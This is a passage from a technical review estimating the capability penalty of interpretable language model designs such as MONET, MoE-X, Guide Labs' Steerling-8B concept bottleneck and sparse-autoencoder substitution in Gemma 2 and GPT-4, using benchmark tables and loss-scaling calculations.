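The losses are nearly equal. But softmax linear units and both variants of MONET had lower coverage than the ordinary model they were meant to improve on. If a constraint doesn't make a model more readable, the lack of a penalty is little evidence of how much readability would raise the loss. MoE-X did improve coverage, though only slightly more than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model did. Its clearest gain was on a second measure, how well the whole board can be reconstructed from its neurons (0.840, against 0.734 for the Switch Transformer).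 MoE-X also had an advantage in these experiments, because the team initialised it with weights from a trained ordinary model.

On ordinary text, Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X has a better perplexity than GPT-2. That comparison favours MoE-X, which uses 180 million active parameters against 124 million at the smaller size and 555 million against 354 million at the larger. The Switch Transformer has the same number of experts and active parameters, so it is the better twin. Taking logarithms of the reported perplexities gives these gaps between MoE-X and the Switch Transformer:

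| Test text | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (web pages) | +0.056 nats | −0.043 nats |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | +0.017 | +0.025 |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) | −0.032 | −0.011 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | +0.090 | +0.013 |

A positive number means that MoE-X predicted worse. On web pages, the sign changes with model size. The two WikiText tests use the same articles and differ mainly in how they treat rare words, but MoE-X predicts better on one and worse on the other. Gaps of a few hundredths of a nat are evidently not reliable here. LAMBADA is the closest to a test of ability, because its final words depend on the whole passage, and its penalty is about 0.02 nats at both sizes. So MoE-X shows no sign of a large deficit in using context, at least over passages this short.

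### MONET and its ordinary twins

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) reports standard benchmark scores for interpretable models and matching ordinary ones at several sizes, which the experiments above lack. Each layer of a MONET model has 262,144 experts. Storing them all separately would take an enormous amount of memory, so the model builds each expert from two parts, with 512 choices for each part (512 × 512 = 262,144). In the horizontal variant, one part supplies the expert's first layer and the other supplies its second. In the vertical variant, each part supplies half of both layers.

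The twins use the LLaMA architecture, Meta's widely copied version of the transformer. Park and colleagues trained both kinds of model from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of mostly educational web text, with the same main settings. The table gives accuracy in per cent on prompts without worked examples for the vertical variant, the better of the two.

| Benchmark | LLaMA 0.77B | MONET 0.85B | LLaMA 1.3B | MONET 1.4B | LLaMA 3.8B | MONET 4.1B |
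|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 38.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 46.8 | 45.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 57.8 | 54.7 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.4 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 52.2 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 70.6 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 75.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 43.1 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 38.6 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
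| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 50.7 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 34.2 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 40.4 | 38.9 |
| Average | 46.3 | 45.3 | 48.4 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 51.1 |

MONET scores below its ordinary counterpart in 17 of the 24 comparisons, above it in six and level with it in one. The average gap is between 0.6 and 1.0 points, with no clear trend by model size. A constraint that lowers scores by about a point is very different from one that multiplies compute by 100, but benchmark scores don't measure how much larger the interpretable model has to be to match the ordinary one.

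### A parameter penalty for each benchmark

Scores for ordinary models at several sizes make it possible to estimate that. On HellaSwag, the largest vertical MONET scored 60.4%, which lies between the LLaMA scores of 55.3% at 1.3 billion parameters and 61.8% at 3.8 billion. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, the ordinary model that would match MONET has

$$1.3 \times \left(\frac{3.8}{1.3}\right)^{\frac{60.4-55.3}{61.8-55.3}} \approx 3.0 \text{ billion parameters.}$$

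MONET has 4.1 billion parameters, about 1.4 times as many as an ordinary model with the same HellaSwag score. This ratio, the parameter penalty, is 1.6 on MMLU, where the matching ordinary model has about 2.5 billion parameters.

MONET scored 1.4 points below its ordinary counterpart on both HellaSwag and MMLU. The same gap is equivalent to losing more parameters on MMLU, because ordinary models gain only 3.7 points there between the two sizes, compared with 6.5 on HellaSwag.

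The difference between 1.4 and 1.6 is too small to be meaningful. If MONET's score on HellaSwag had been a point higher or lower, the penalty would have been 1.2 or 1.6. On MMLU it would have been 1.2 or 2.2. An error of a point is ordinary. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports about that much variation between repeated runs on MMLU. The LLaMA scores at either end of the line also contain errors.

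Other results from the same paper confirm that the ranking is unstable. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest vertical MONET has a penalty of 1.5 on HellaSwag and 1.4 on MMLU, which reverses the order. The next table repeats the zero-example calculation for both variants at two sizes. For the 1.4-billion-parameter models, the line runs between the two smaller LLaMA models. An entry of "over 1.8" means MONET scored below even the 0.77-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

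| Benchmark | Vertical, 1.4B | Vertical, 4.1B | Horizontal, 1.4B | Horizontal, 4.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.4 | 1.4 | over 1.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 1.3 | 1.6 | over 1.8 | 1.9 |
| ARC | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| PIQA | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.2 | 1.7 | over 1.8 | 2.4 |
| WinoGrande | over 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The table leaves out SIQA and OpenBookQA. The ordinary models don't improve with size on SIQA. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, and the ordinary models gain less than 3 points on it across the whole range of sizes.

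No benchmark consistently has the highest penalty. WinoGrande has the highest for the vertical variant at both sizes, but the lowest for the horizontal variant at 1.4 billion parameters. At the largest size, the horizontal variant's parameter penalties are 2.3 on HellaSwag and 1.9 on MMLU, and a one-point change in the MMLU score would more than close the gap. So although this variant loses more points on HellaSwag (4.2 to 5.2, depending on size) than on MMLU (about 2), the raw scores don't establish that the design harms judgments of everyday plausibility more than exam knowledge.

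In these figures, the horizontal variant of MONET has a larger penalty than the vertical one on most benchmarks, although both have the same number of experts and about the same number of parameters. How MONET assembles its experts therefore affects its penalty at least as much as the choice among these benchmarks does.

### Parameters, compute and missing losses

Many mixture-of-experts models can add parameters without adding much compute, because they skip most of the experts for each token. MONET's implementation instead computes all the expert parts for every token and then gives most of them a weight of zero, so its compute grows roughly in step with its parameter count. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 8.9% more parameters than its ordinary counterpart and uses 8.3% more operations to process the same text. The increase in operations is this small because four successive layers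 share one choice of experts. Park and colleagues also trained a version that chose experts separately in every layer. It needed 29% more operations than the ordinary model and scored about the same as the version with shared choices.

The fixed amount of training text is a bigger obstacle to estimating the compute penalty. All the models were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 77 per parameter for the middle LLaMA model and 26 for the largest. The compute penalty depends on what an ordinary model needs when its developer can choose a smaller model with more text, or a larger one with less, within a fixed compute budget. The developer of a MONET model could make the same choice, so the ratio could move in either direction. The operation counts also don't measure speed on real hardware.

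Park and colleagues also don't report pretraining losses for these models, so we can't make the most important comparison here, between MONET's loss-based penalty and its benchmark-based one. If the loss-based penalty were also about 1.4, loss would have predicted the benchmarks well, but if it were 1.0 or 3, loss would have predicted them poorly. Yang and colleagues found that both variants of MONET matched an ordinary model's loss on chess notation, but that result can't substitute for the missing losses, since a model's loss on chess notation need not reflect its loss on English.

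### Subjects, readability and code

MMLU can also show whether MONET lost knowledge in particular fields. Park and colleagues list scores in 14 subject groups for a 1.4-billion-parameter MONET and a LLaMA model of equivalent size, as the baseline for an experiment on deleting knowledge. MONET scored higher in seven groups and lower in the other seven. It trailed by 3 to 4 points in computer science, economics and biology, and led by 3 to 4 points in engineering and mathematics.

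MONET's leads in engineering and mathematics are not impressive. The engineering group has 145 questions, and MONET answered only five more correctly than the ordinary model. In mathematics, the ordinary model scored 22%, which is worse than guessing, and MONET scored 25%, which is no better than guessing, so neither showed measurable ability. Many of the groups have only a few hundred questions, so MONET's deficits elsewhere could also be due to chance. The scores are not evidence that MONET lost one field of knowledge in particular.

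The deletion experiment is evidence that MONET is more readable than its twin, contrary to the coverage scores on chess. Park and colleagues identified and removed the experts that respond mainly to one subject. Removing the chemistry experts lowered MONET's chemistry score by 5.5 points and its scores in other subjects by 0.3 on average. The closest equivalent in the LLaMA model was removing neurons that respond to chemistry, which lowered its chemistry score by 3.0 points and its other scores by 0.9. For biology, the drops were 4.7 and 0.4 points in MONET, and 5.1 and 1.2 in LLaMA.

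The two measures of readability need not agree. An expert can specialise in chemistry without any part of the network corresponding to a single property of a chessboard. Yang and colleagues suspect that building experts from shared parts ties their activity together, which would make individual experts harder to read. Until researchers settle on a common measure, it is hard to say how much readability MONET's modest penalty buys. (The paper also tests sparse autoencoders in Google's Gemma 2 model, which involves replacing activations after training instead of constraining the model from the start.)

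The only coding results are in the appendix. Park and colleagues trained a separate 1.4-billion-parameter model, CodeMONET, on 100 billion tokens of code. They tested it on programming problems in several languages and reported pass@100, the estimated share of problems that at least one of 100 attempts would solve.

| Language | CodeMONET, pass@100 |
|---|---|
| Python | 31.6% |
| JavaScript | 30.4% |
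| Java | 28.7% |
| PHP | 28.2% |
| C++ | 27.4% |
| Lua | 17.0% |

These are the model's six best languages out of the 22 in the benchmark. The scores show that a model of this design can write short working programs, but they don't give a penalty because no matched ordinary model was trained on the same code. Pass@100 could also understate the penalty, since two models can have similar pass@100 scores while one of them succeeds far more often on the first try. A developer who uses a model's first answer cares about that first-try success rate, which is much lower than pass@100.

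Removing the experts that specialise in Python from CodeMONET cut its Python score from 31.6% to 1.1%, while its scores in the other five languages fell by an average of 1.1 points. Such selective control is useful to a developer who wants to remove an ability, but this result doesn't measure how much performance was lost by making the model interpretable.

### Other designs and untested tasks

Several further designs have no comparison of this kind. Concept bottleneck large language models (CB-LLMs) pass information through named concepts and through a second, unlabelled pathway, which training discourages from carrying information about the concepts, according to the survey by Gao and colleagues. Tests of CB-LLMs have mainly covered text classification and steering of generated text, which are much narrower abilities than a general benchmark covers. Codebook features restrict a network's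 internal states to combinations of vectors from a learned list, and according to the same survey, the published results come from relatively small models and a limited set of tasks. Mixture-of-decoders layers, which Oldfield and colleagues introduced in 2025, replace layers in a model that is already trained, so their accuracy losses belong with those of other substitution methods.

Each connection in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network applies a learned curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a number, and a person can plot and inspect that curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hou and colleagues (2025), who found that as these networks grow, they often train less stably, need more compute and perform worse than standard ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated them at the scale of large language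 models. A penalty measured on today's small versions would therefore be a poor guide to the penalty in a large one.

The explanations for an uneven penalty differ most in their predictions about copying from earlier text, recalling obscure facts and reasoning in several steps. MONET's eight benchmarks hardly separate these abilities. In each, the model chooses among a few short answers, which it can often do by judging which answer sounds most likely. None of the matched comparisons above covers arithmetic problems that need written working, retrieval from long documents, writing or repairing programs, or agentic tasks with tools. The concept-bottleneck models of Madsen and colleagues provide evidence on some of these tasks.

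For most of the designs here, small scale is the immediate reason. The weight-sparse models read at most 256 tokens at a time in most experiments, and the MoE-X models read 1,024 when trained on ordinary text, while a single agentic task can take many thousands of tokens. An ordinary model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would also solve very few multi-step problems, so accuracy scores could hardly show a penalty. Researchers could still compare the probabilities that MONET and its twins assign to correct worked solutions, without training new models.

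## Loss forecasts and benchmark scores for Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has published the pretraining losses and task scores needed to compare the two penalties, but for different models. In the Steerling-8B technical report, Madsen and colleagues give losses for small models with and without a concept bottleneck, and task scores for Steerling itself, which has no counterpart trained without the bottleneck. The losses suggest that the penalty doesn't grow with scale, but they are weaker evidence for a fixed penalty than the company claims. The task scores are very uneven, and the best-supported explanations are the training schedule and the data, not interpretability.

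### The concept module

The concept module sits just before Steerling's output layer and rewrites the internal state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers at each position, as a sum:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first term sums directions for 33,732 known concepts, which an automated pipeline labelled in the training text. The second sums directions for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever these two terms leave out.

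The residual makes up any difference, so the sum always equals the original state, and the finished model can compute anything an ordinary one can. The constraint acts through training. Dropout randomly removes some of the residual, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so that the model learns not to depend on it. An extra loss term trains the model to detect the labelled concepts, and for much of training the correct labels sometimes replace the model's predictions. The 32 layers below the module are ordinary transformer layers. This design constrains the model much less than weight sparsity does, so a small penalty here would be weak evidence about designs that make every layer readable.

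In a forum post about the model's release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader compares the design to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output layer. The reader worries that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts don't cause its decisions. The sum is exact, but it doesn't show how the layers below produced the state. If the worry is justified, the penalty might be low partly because the constraint is weak.

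When the team trained a smaller model, with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone and no residual, its HellaSwag accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with the residual and 25% for chance. Its validation loss was also well above the baseline's throughout training. Yet Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the 8-billion-parameter model, reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results could be right if a model needs the residual mainly while it is learning its concepts.

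### Loss with and without concepts

The loss experiments cover a left-to-right transformer, a diffusion model, and a version of each with the concept module. The team trained each of these four families at four compute budgets, using four to six model sizes per budget and adjusting the amount of text to keep compute roughly equal. A curve fitted to the losses at each budget gives the best loss for that budget, and a power law fitted to a family's four best losses gives the exponent. A separate fit to all the runs gives the loss floor.

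| Family | Exponent | Fitted floor (nats) | 90% interval for the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.060 | 1.857 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.070 | 1.193 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 2.658 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 1.942 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds "a small per-backbone offset" rather than a growing penalty. The company's summary of the report describes lines with the same slope and a small constant gap between them.

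The exponents don't fit that description. Suppose ordinary models have exponent $b$ and concept models have exponent $b'$. The compute penalty then changes with the budget $C$ as

$$\text{compute penalty} \propto C^{\,1 - b'/b},$$

which is constant only if the exponents are equal. With the fitted values, every tenfold increase in compute divides the penalty by about 1.5 for left-to-right models and 2.3 for diffusion models. Steerling used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Between $10^{20}$ operations and that budget, the diffusion penalty would shrink 11-fold, so unless it started above 11, concept models would end up cheaper to train than ordinary ones.

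That is hard to believe, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim it. They think the concept models' exponents are too steep because even the smallest model has the same library of concepts as the largest. The next table shows how much that library adds to each model. The last column uses the team's formula for counting operations.

| Backbone parameters | Concept module's share of all parameters | Compute per token, relative to the backbone alone |
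|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 89% | 2.9 |
| 87 million | 55% | 1.5 |
| 401 million | 26% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 1.1 |
| Steerling-8B | 4% | 1.03 |

Part of the penalty is therefore overhead, as with weight sparsity, but here the overhead shrinks as the backbone grows. The fits combine this overhead with any damage to the model's abilities, so the fitted penalty could shrink even if the damage stayed constant or grew slowly.

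The floors don't help either. They differ because the fits are poorly determined. Taken literally, the left-to-right fits mean that no ordinary model, with any amount of compute, could get within 0.66 nats of the best concept model, even though an ordinary model can represent anything that a concept model with a residual can. The intervals show how uncertain the floors are. In June the interval for left-to-right concept models ran from 0.61 to 1.36. Madsen and colleagues widened it in an August revision, and it now slightly overlaps the interval for ordinary models.

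The listed compute budgets also span only a factor of about 50, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3.09 \times 10^{20}$ operations, although the report describes the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude. The factor is 17 for the ordinary models alone and 31 for the concept models alone. A penalty that grew quickly over this range would probably have shown up, so the sweeps are evidence against one, but they don't establish the size of the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

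### The forecast for 8 billion parameters

Guide Labs also used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast the loss of Steerling, whose budget was about 250 times the largest in the sweep. The curve with a floor predicted 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight power law predicted 2.25, which was 0.47 nats too low.

Steerling-8B's loss was 0.11 nats higher than forecast, which is a good result for such a long extrapolation but corresponds to a large difference in compute. Its loss was 0.78 nats above the fitted floor of 1.94 nats, compared with a predicted 0.67. A curve with that floor that connects the largest sweep budget to the forecast has an exponent of about 0.13. On that curve, a model would reach Steerling's loss with roughly a third of its compute. Steerling also differed from the small models in its data and masking schedule, so the higher loss has several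 possible causes.

More importantly, the forecast compares a concept model with a prediction for concept models, so it doesn't measure a penalty. That would require a comparison with an ordinary diffusion model given the same compute, and the fits are too uncertain to predict that model's loss. They put the loss floor for ordinary diffusion models at 2.66 nats, only 0.06 below the loss Steerling reached, but the interval runs from 1.95 to 2.84. If the floor is 2.84, ordinary diffusion models could never match Steerling, whereas if it is 1.95, they could be far ahead.

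Another problem with diffusion losses is that the scaling exponent depends on how many tokens the evaluator masks. For ordinary diffusion models, Madsen and colleagues found an exponent of 0.120 with 10% of the tokens masked and 0.013 with 90% masked, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 24% and 3%, respectively. Four reasonable ways of averaging over masking rates gave exponents from 0.039 to 0.071, a wider spread than the difference the concept module made. The report also cites von Rütte and colleagues (2025), who found that diffusion families ranked differently on validation loss than on downstream tasks.

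### The missing task scores

The sweeps contain no task scores. Guide Labs came closest to measuring a task penalty with an earlier set of matched models. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained left-to-right and diffusion models at three sizes each, with and without concepts, and tracked their average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. The paired curves almost overlapped, and the gaps were smallest in the larger models. The post describes interpretability as a "fixed tax" on this basis.

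This is decent evidence that the module doesn't do broad damage. But all five tests are multiple choice, none covers mathematics or code, and a gain on one test can offset a loss on another in the average. The equations in the post also leave out the residual, and the team later found that removing it hurt performance, so the result may not apply exactly to Steerling's design.

### Level loss and falling exam scores

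Validation loss did not track all of Steerling-8B's benchmark scores during pretraining. Over 1.2 trillion tokens, the loss fell quickly in the first half and then levelled off. HellaSwag and PIQA scores rose and stayed near their peaks. The MMLU score peaked around the midpoint and then lost about a quarter of its value, ending at 29.8%. This implies a peak of about 40%, so the model lost roughly two-thirds of its above-chance score while the loss barely changed. The WinoGrande score also declined.

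Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop in the two scores to the masking schedule. During pretraining, they gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%. The scores began to fall around when this share passed 50%, which left the model little visible text to work from.

The validation loss may not have shown the damage because it gives every masking rate equal weight. If a model got better at predicting mostly masked text but worse at nearly complete text, such as an exam question, its average loss could stay the same.

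The team had chosen this schedule partly because its validation loss was very slightly lower than that of uniform masking in a test on the model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. Uniform masking draws the masking rate evenly between 5% and 95%. HellaSwag and a continuous version of the MMLU score showed no clear difference at that size, so choosing by small-scale task scores would not have prevented the mistake either.

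### Mathematics recovers and code lags

At the end of pretraining, Steerling could do little mathematics and almost no programming. The team then ran mid-training, a shorter second stage on better-chosen data, for 150 billion tokens. Before choosing a recipe, they tried several alternatives for 10 billion tokens each, starting from the same pretrained model. The table gives scores in per cent. MBPP is another test of short Python programs.

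| Training after the 1.2 trillion tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 14.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 67.3 |
| 10 billion tokens, mixed data, uniform masking | 41.6 | 32.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 69.3 |
| 10 billion tokens, heavy masking | 28.0 | 35.5 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 68.6 |
| 10 billion tokens, half of it mathematics | 37.6 | 44.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 68.1 |
| 10 billion tokens, code only | 30.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 63.0 |
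| 150 billion tokens, final recipe | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 70.3 |

The second and third rows are the best evidence about masking. Both runs had the concept module, but the choice of masking schedule moved MMLU by 13.6 points and GSM8K by 2.7 points in the opposite direction, and left HumanEval unchanged. Someone who compared only the heavily masked model with an outside competitor could easily have concluded that interpretability severely harms exam knowledge.

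The main problem for mathematics was the data. Pretraining included only slightly more than 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code combined. A run with 5 billion tokens from a mathematics collection tripled the GSM8K score, so the concept module didn't stop the model from learning to solve school word problems, though it may still have lowered performance.

The evidence on code is less clear. Madsen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the shortage of code in pretraining, but training on 10 billion tokens of only code raised HumanEval just from 4.9% to 6.1%, or from 8 solved problems to 10. The final recipe, with about 31 billion tokens of code, brought the total to 14. MBPP improved more, from 0.4% to 11.0%. Too little code may still be the explanation, since 10 billion tokens is a modest addition to the roughly 91 billion in pretraining. The concept library could also be the cause,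 though no experiment tests this. It consists mostly of topics, which may poorly describe what matters in a program.

### Comparison with other open models

The peer comparison in the report covers six base models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling. Steerling averages 51.6% over seven benchmarks, about 11% below the peers' mean of 57.8%. The next table shows Steerling's score minus each peer's, in points, and each peer's compute relative to Steerling's.

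| Benchmark | Steerling-8B | LLaMA 2 7B (2×) | DeepSeek 7B (2×) | LLaDA 8B (2×) | OLMo 2 7B (4×) | Gemma 1 7B (5×) | LLaMA 3 8B (16×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | −5.7 | −5.1 | −0.2 | −13.5 | −10.9 | −8.8 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | −8.3 | −6.3 | −10.6 | −13.0 | −8.1 | −13.1 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | −3.2 | −3.3 | +2.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 | −4.7 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | +0.5 | −1.8 | −19.5 | −17.3 | −17.9 | −19.0 |
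| ARC-Challenge | 52.3 | +6.0 | +4.2 | +6.4 | −27.5 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| GSM8K | 44.4 | +31.3 | +27.0 | −25.9 | −23.1 | −2.0 | −4.3 |
| Math (harder problems) | 8.0 | +3.7 | +2.0 | −23.4 | −11.1 | −16.3 | −8.0 |

Steerling's relative strengths and weaknesses depend almost entirely on which model it is compared with. It is excellent at school mathematics and weakest on WinoGrande when compared with LLaMA 2, but school mathematics is its largest deficit against LLaDA, an ordinary diffusion model with a similar budget. The table is therefore a poor basis for judging which abilities the concept module harms most. WinoGrande is the closest to a consistent weakness, with Steerling 6 to 13 points behind every peer, but it is also one of the two benchmarks where scores declined under heavy masking.

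Most of the peer models' scores come from their developers' own reports, and the large gap on ARC-Challenge between OLMo 2 (79.8%) and LLaMA 3 (53.1%) suggests that teams may test differently.

The comparison also omits both coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Steerling averages 42.4% on the seven benchmarks the team used to judge mid-training, which include these two. The peer comparison replaces them with PIQA and Math, and the average rises to 51.6%. The omission is unfortunate because coding is among the most commercially important abilities of language models and one of Steerling's weakest.

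### Why the scores don't give a penalty

Steerling differs from each peer in having a concept module, less compute, different data, and a harmful masking schedule for much of pretraining. It is also a diffusion model, unlike every peer except LLaDA. The ablations show that masking and data can each move a single benchmark by more than 10 points. They can't show the effect of the concept module, because every ablation run included it.

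LLaDA provides limited evidence about the effect of the diffusion backbone. Its scores of 65.9% on MMLU and 70.3% on GSM8K show that a diffusion model can score well on both. But Steerling's diffusion is more restricted, because a token can attend to earlier blocks and its own 64-token block but not to later blocks. LLaDA also used about twice the compute and different data, so its lead over Steerling doesn't measure the penalty from the concept module.

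Guide Labs chose diffusion partly for interpretability, because a trained mask token gives a natural baseline for measuring how much each word of the prompt mattered, and left-to-right models have no such token. If interpretable models need diffusion, the interpretability penalty should include any ability lost by giving up left-to-right prediction, and the right matched comparison is an ordinary left-to-right model. If they don't, the right comparison is a diffusion model without concepts. The sweeps treat the two backbones separately, so they measure only the penalty from adding concepts.

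Training Steerling-8B to respond when a user amplifies a concept seems to have little effect on its benchmark scores. The team interleaved short phases of this training into one run and compared it with an otherwise identical run. MMLU rose by 1.4 points, GSM8K fell by 1.6, and three other benchmarks changed by less than a point. Both runs included the concept module, so the comparison doesn't measure how the module itself affects performance.

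The published results are compatible with very different penalties because there is no unconstrained 8-billion-parameter model to compare against. An ordinary diffusion model trained on the same data with the same schedules might have scored 47% on MMLU, which would make the module's penalty almost zero, or 60%, which would make it nearly 14 points. The penalties on GSM8K and the coding tests are also uncertain, and the size of the penalty may vary between benchmarks.

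Training a full-size twin without the concept module would take a lot of compute, since pretraining Steerling took 320 A100 processors about 21 days. The team could start with the small models from the loss sweeps, which already come in families with and without concepts. These models are too weak for ordinary accuracy on MMLU or HumanEval to be useful, but the team could use the continuous MMLU score from its ablations and a similar score for correct programs. Comparing those scores at equal loss would directly test whether the concept module changes benchmark performance at a given loss.

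Guide Labs' later *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) analyses how the readability of the concept models depends on model size and training data, and adds no task scores. Larger models detect the labelled concepts more accurately and keep known and unknown concepts more distinct. More training text brings each concept's direction closer to the meaning of its label. No single split of a compute budget between model size and training text is best for all of these properties, and the split that gives the lowest loss is a compromise. A developer who wanted the clearest possible concepts would have to use a different split and accept a higher loss than the sweeps' best results indicate.

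## Replacing a trained model's activations with interpretable ones

Steerling-8B has no unconstrained counterpart to compare it with. A substitution experiment doesn't need a second model, because researchers run one trained model twice, first as normal and then with interpretable approximations in place of some of its activations. The weights, training data and test questions are identical, so any drop in score comes from the approximations. The drawback is that the original model was never trained with them. In the experiments below, replacing activations in one layer lowers scores modestly on most tests, and replacing them in many layers at once can eliminate almost all of the model's performance. Changes in loss have sometimes tracked the drop in task scores well, but in one case they did not reveal a near-total collapse.

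### From activations to features and back

The procedure starts with a finished model and one place inside it, such as the output of a middle layer. Researchers collect the activations $x$ that appear there as the model reads text, and train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them. In the version that Gao and colleagues applied to GPT-4 in 2024, the encoder gives every feature a score and keeps only the $k$ highest:

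$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The list $z$ is the readable part. Nearly all its entries are zero, and ideally each nonzero entry stands for a recognisable property of the text. The decoder turns $z$ back into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation $x$. Researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ at every position, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

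Many papers report the result as "loss recovered", which compares this damage with the damage from setting every activation at that place to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Neuronpedia's online catalogue entry *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives all three losses for an autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The loss is 2.94 nats for the original model, 3.05 with the rebuilt activations and 12.44 with zeros. Loss recovered is therefore 9.39/9.50, or 99%. Zeroing a whole layer leaves the model so little information that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. On the scaling curves from Madsen and colleagues' left-to-right models, with or without a floor, the rise from 2.94 to 3.05 nats is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of a little over 1.8.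 Even with 99% of the loss recovered, the damage can therefore be equivalent to losing nearly half of the training compute, though Gemma's own curve may differ.

Gao and colleagues proposed the compute equivalent for this reason. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was inserted five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, a model from 2023. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Making a single layer readable therefore carried a tenfold compute penalty. No benchmark scores accompany this figure, so we don't know whether GPT-4 also programmed or reasoned like a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

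A bigger autoencoder would help only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error on GPT-4, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. Part of it shrinks as the number of features grows, and the rest is a floor that depends only on $k$:

$$\text{floor} = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

With 32 active features per token, the error floor is about 0.20, which, taken literally, means that even an unlimited supply of features would leave a fifth of the variation unexplained. Raising $k$ to 128 lowers the floor only to about 0.18 and gives a reader four times as many active features to follow. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error at a fixed $k$, so the penalty from substitution might grow with model size unless the autoencoders grow too.

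### Eight benchmarks with Gemma 2 2B

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which includes autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. To compare MONET with Gemma Scope, Park and colleagues ran Gemma on the same eight benchmarks, replacing its activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions.

They replaced activations in two places, the output of the MLPs and the residual stream. The MLPs are the sub-layers that process each position separately and hold most of a transformer's weights. The residual stream is the running total to which every sub-layer adds its output, and is unrelated to the leftover term in Steerling. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the benchmarks, with autoencoders of about 65,000 features. It leaves out SIQA and OpenBookQA for the same reasons as in the MONET comparison.

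| Benchmark (chance) | Original | MLP outputs rebuilt | Residual stream rebuilt | Above-chance score lost, MLP | Rough compute ratio, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (25) | 43.2 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 59% | over 67 |
| ARC (about 25) | 65.1 | 47.3 | 25.9 | 44% | 63 |
| HellaSwag (25) | 70.9 | 53.7 | 25.9 | 37% | 48 |
| PIQA (50) | 79.2 | 72.3 | 50.6 | 24% | 46 |
| WinoGrande (50) | 63.0 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 52% | 20 |
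| CommonsenseQA (20) | 48.2 | 40.1 | 23.9 | 29% | 15 |

With the residual stream rebuilt, the model is close to guessing on all six tasks. With only the MLP outputs rebuilt, it keeps some of its above-chance score on every task, but loses 59% of it on MMLU and only 24% on PIQA. Without a comparison with ordinary models, these unequal drops can't show that readable activations are especially bad for exam knowledge.

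The last column attempts that comparison, using the LLaMA models that Park and colleagues trained as MONET's twins. On HellaSwag, the damaged Gemma scores 53.7%, which by interpolation is the score of a LLaMA model with about 1.08 billion parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Gemma has 2.6 billion parameters and Google trained it on 2 trillion tokens, against 100 billion for LLaMA, so the ratio is

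$$\frac{2.6 \times 2000}{1.08 \times 100} \approx 48.$$

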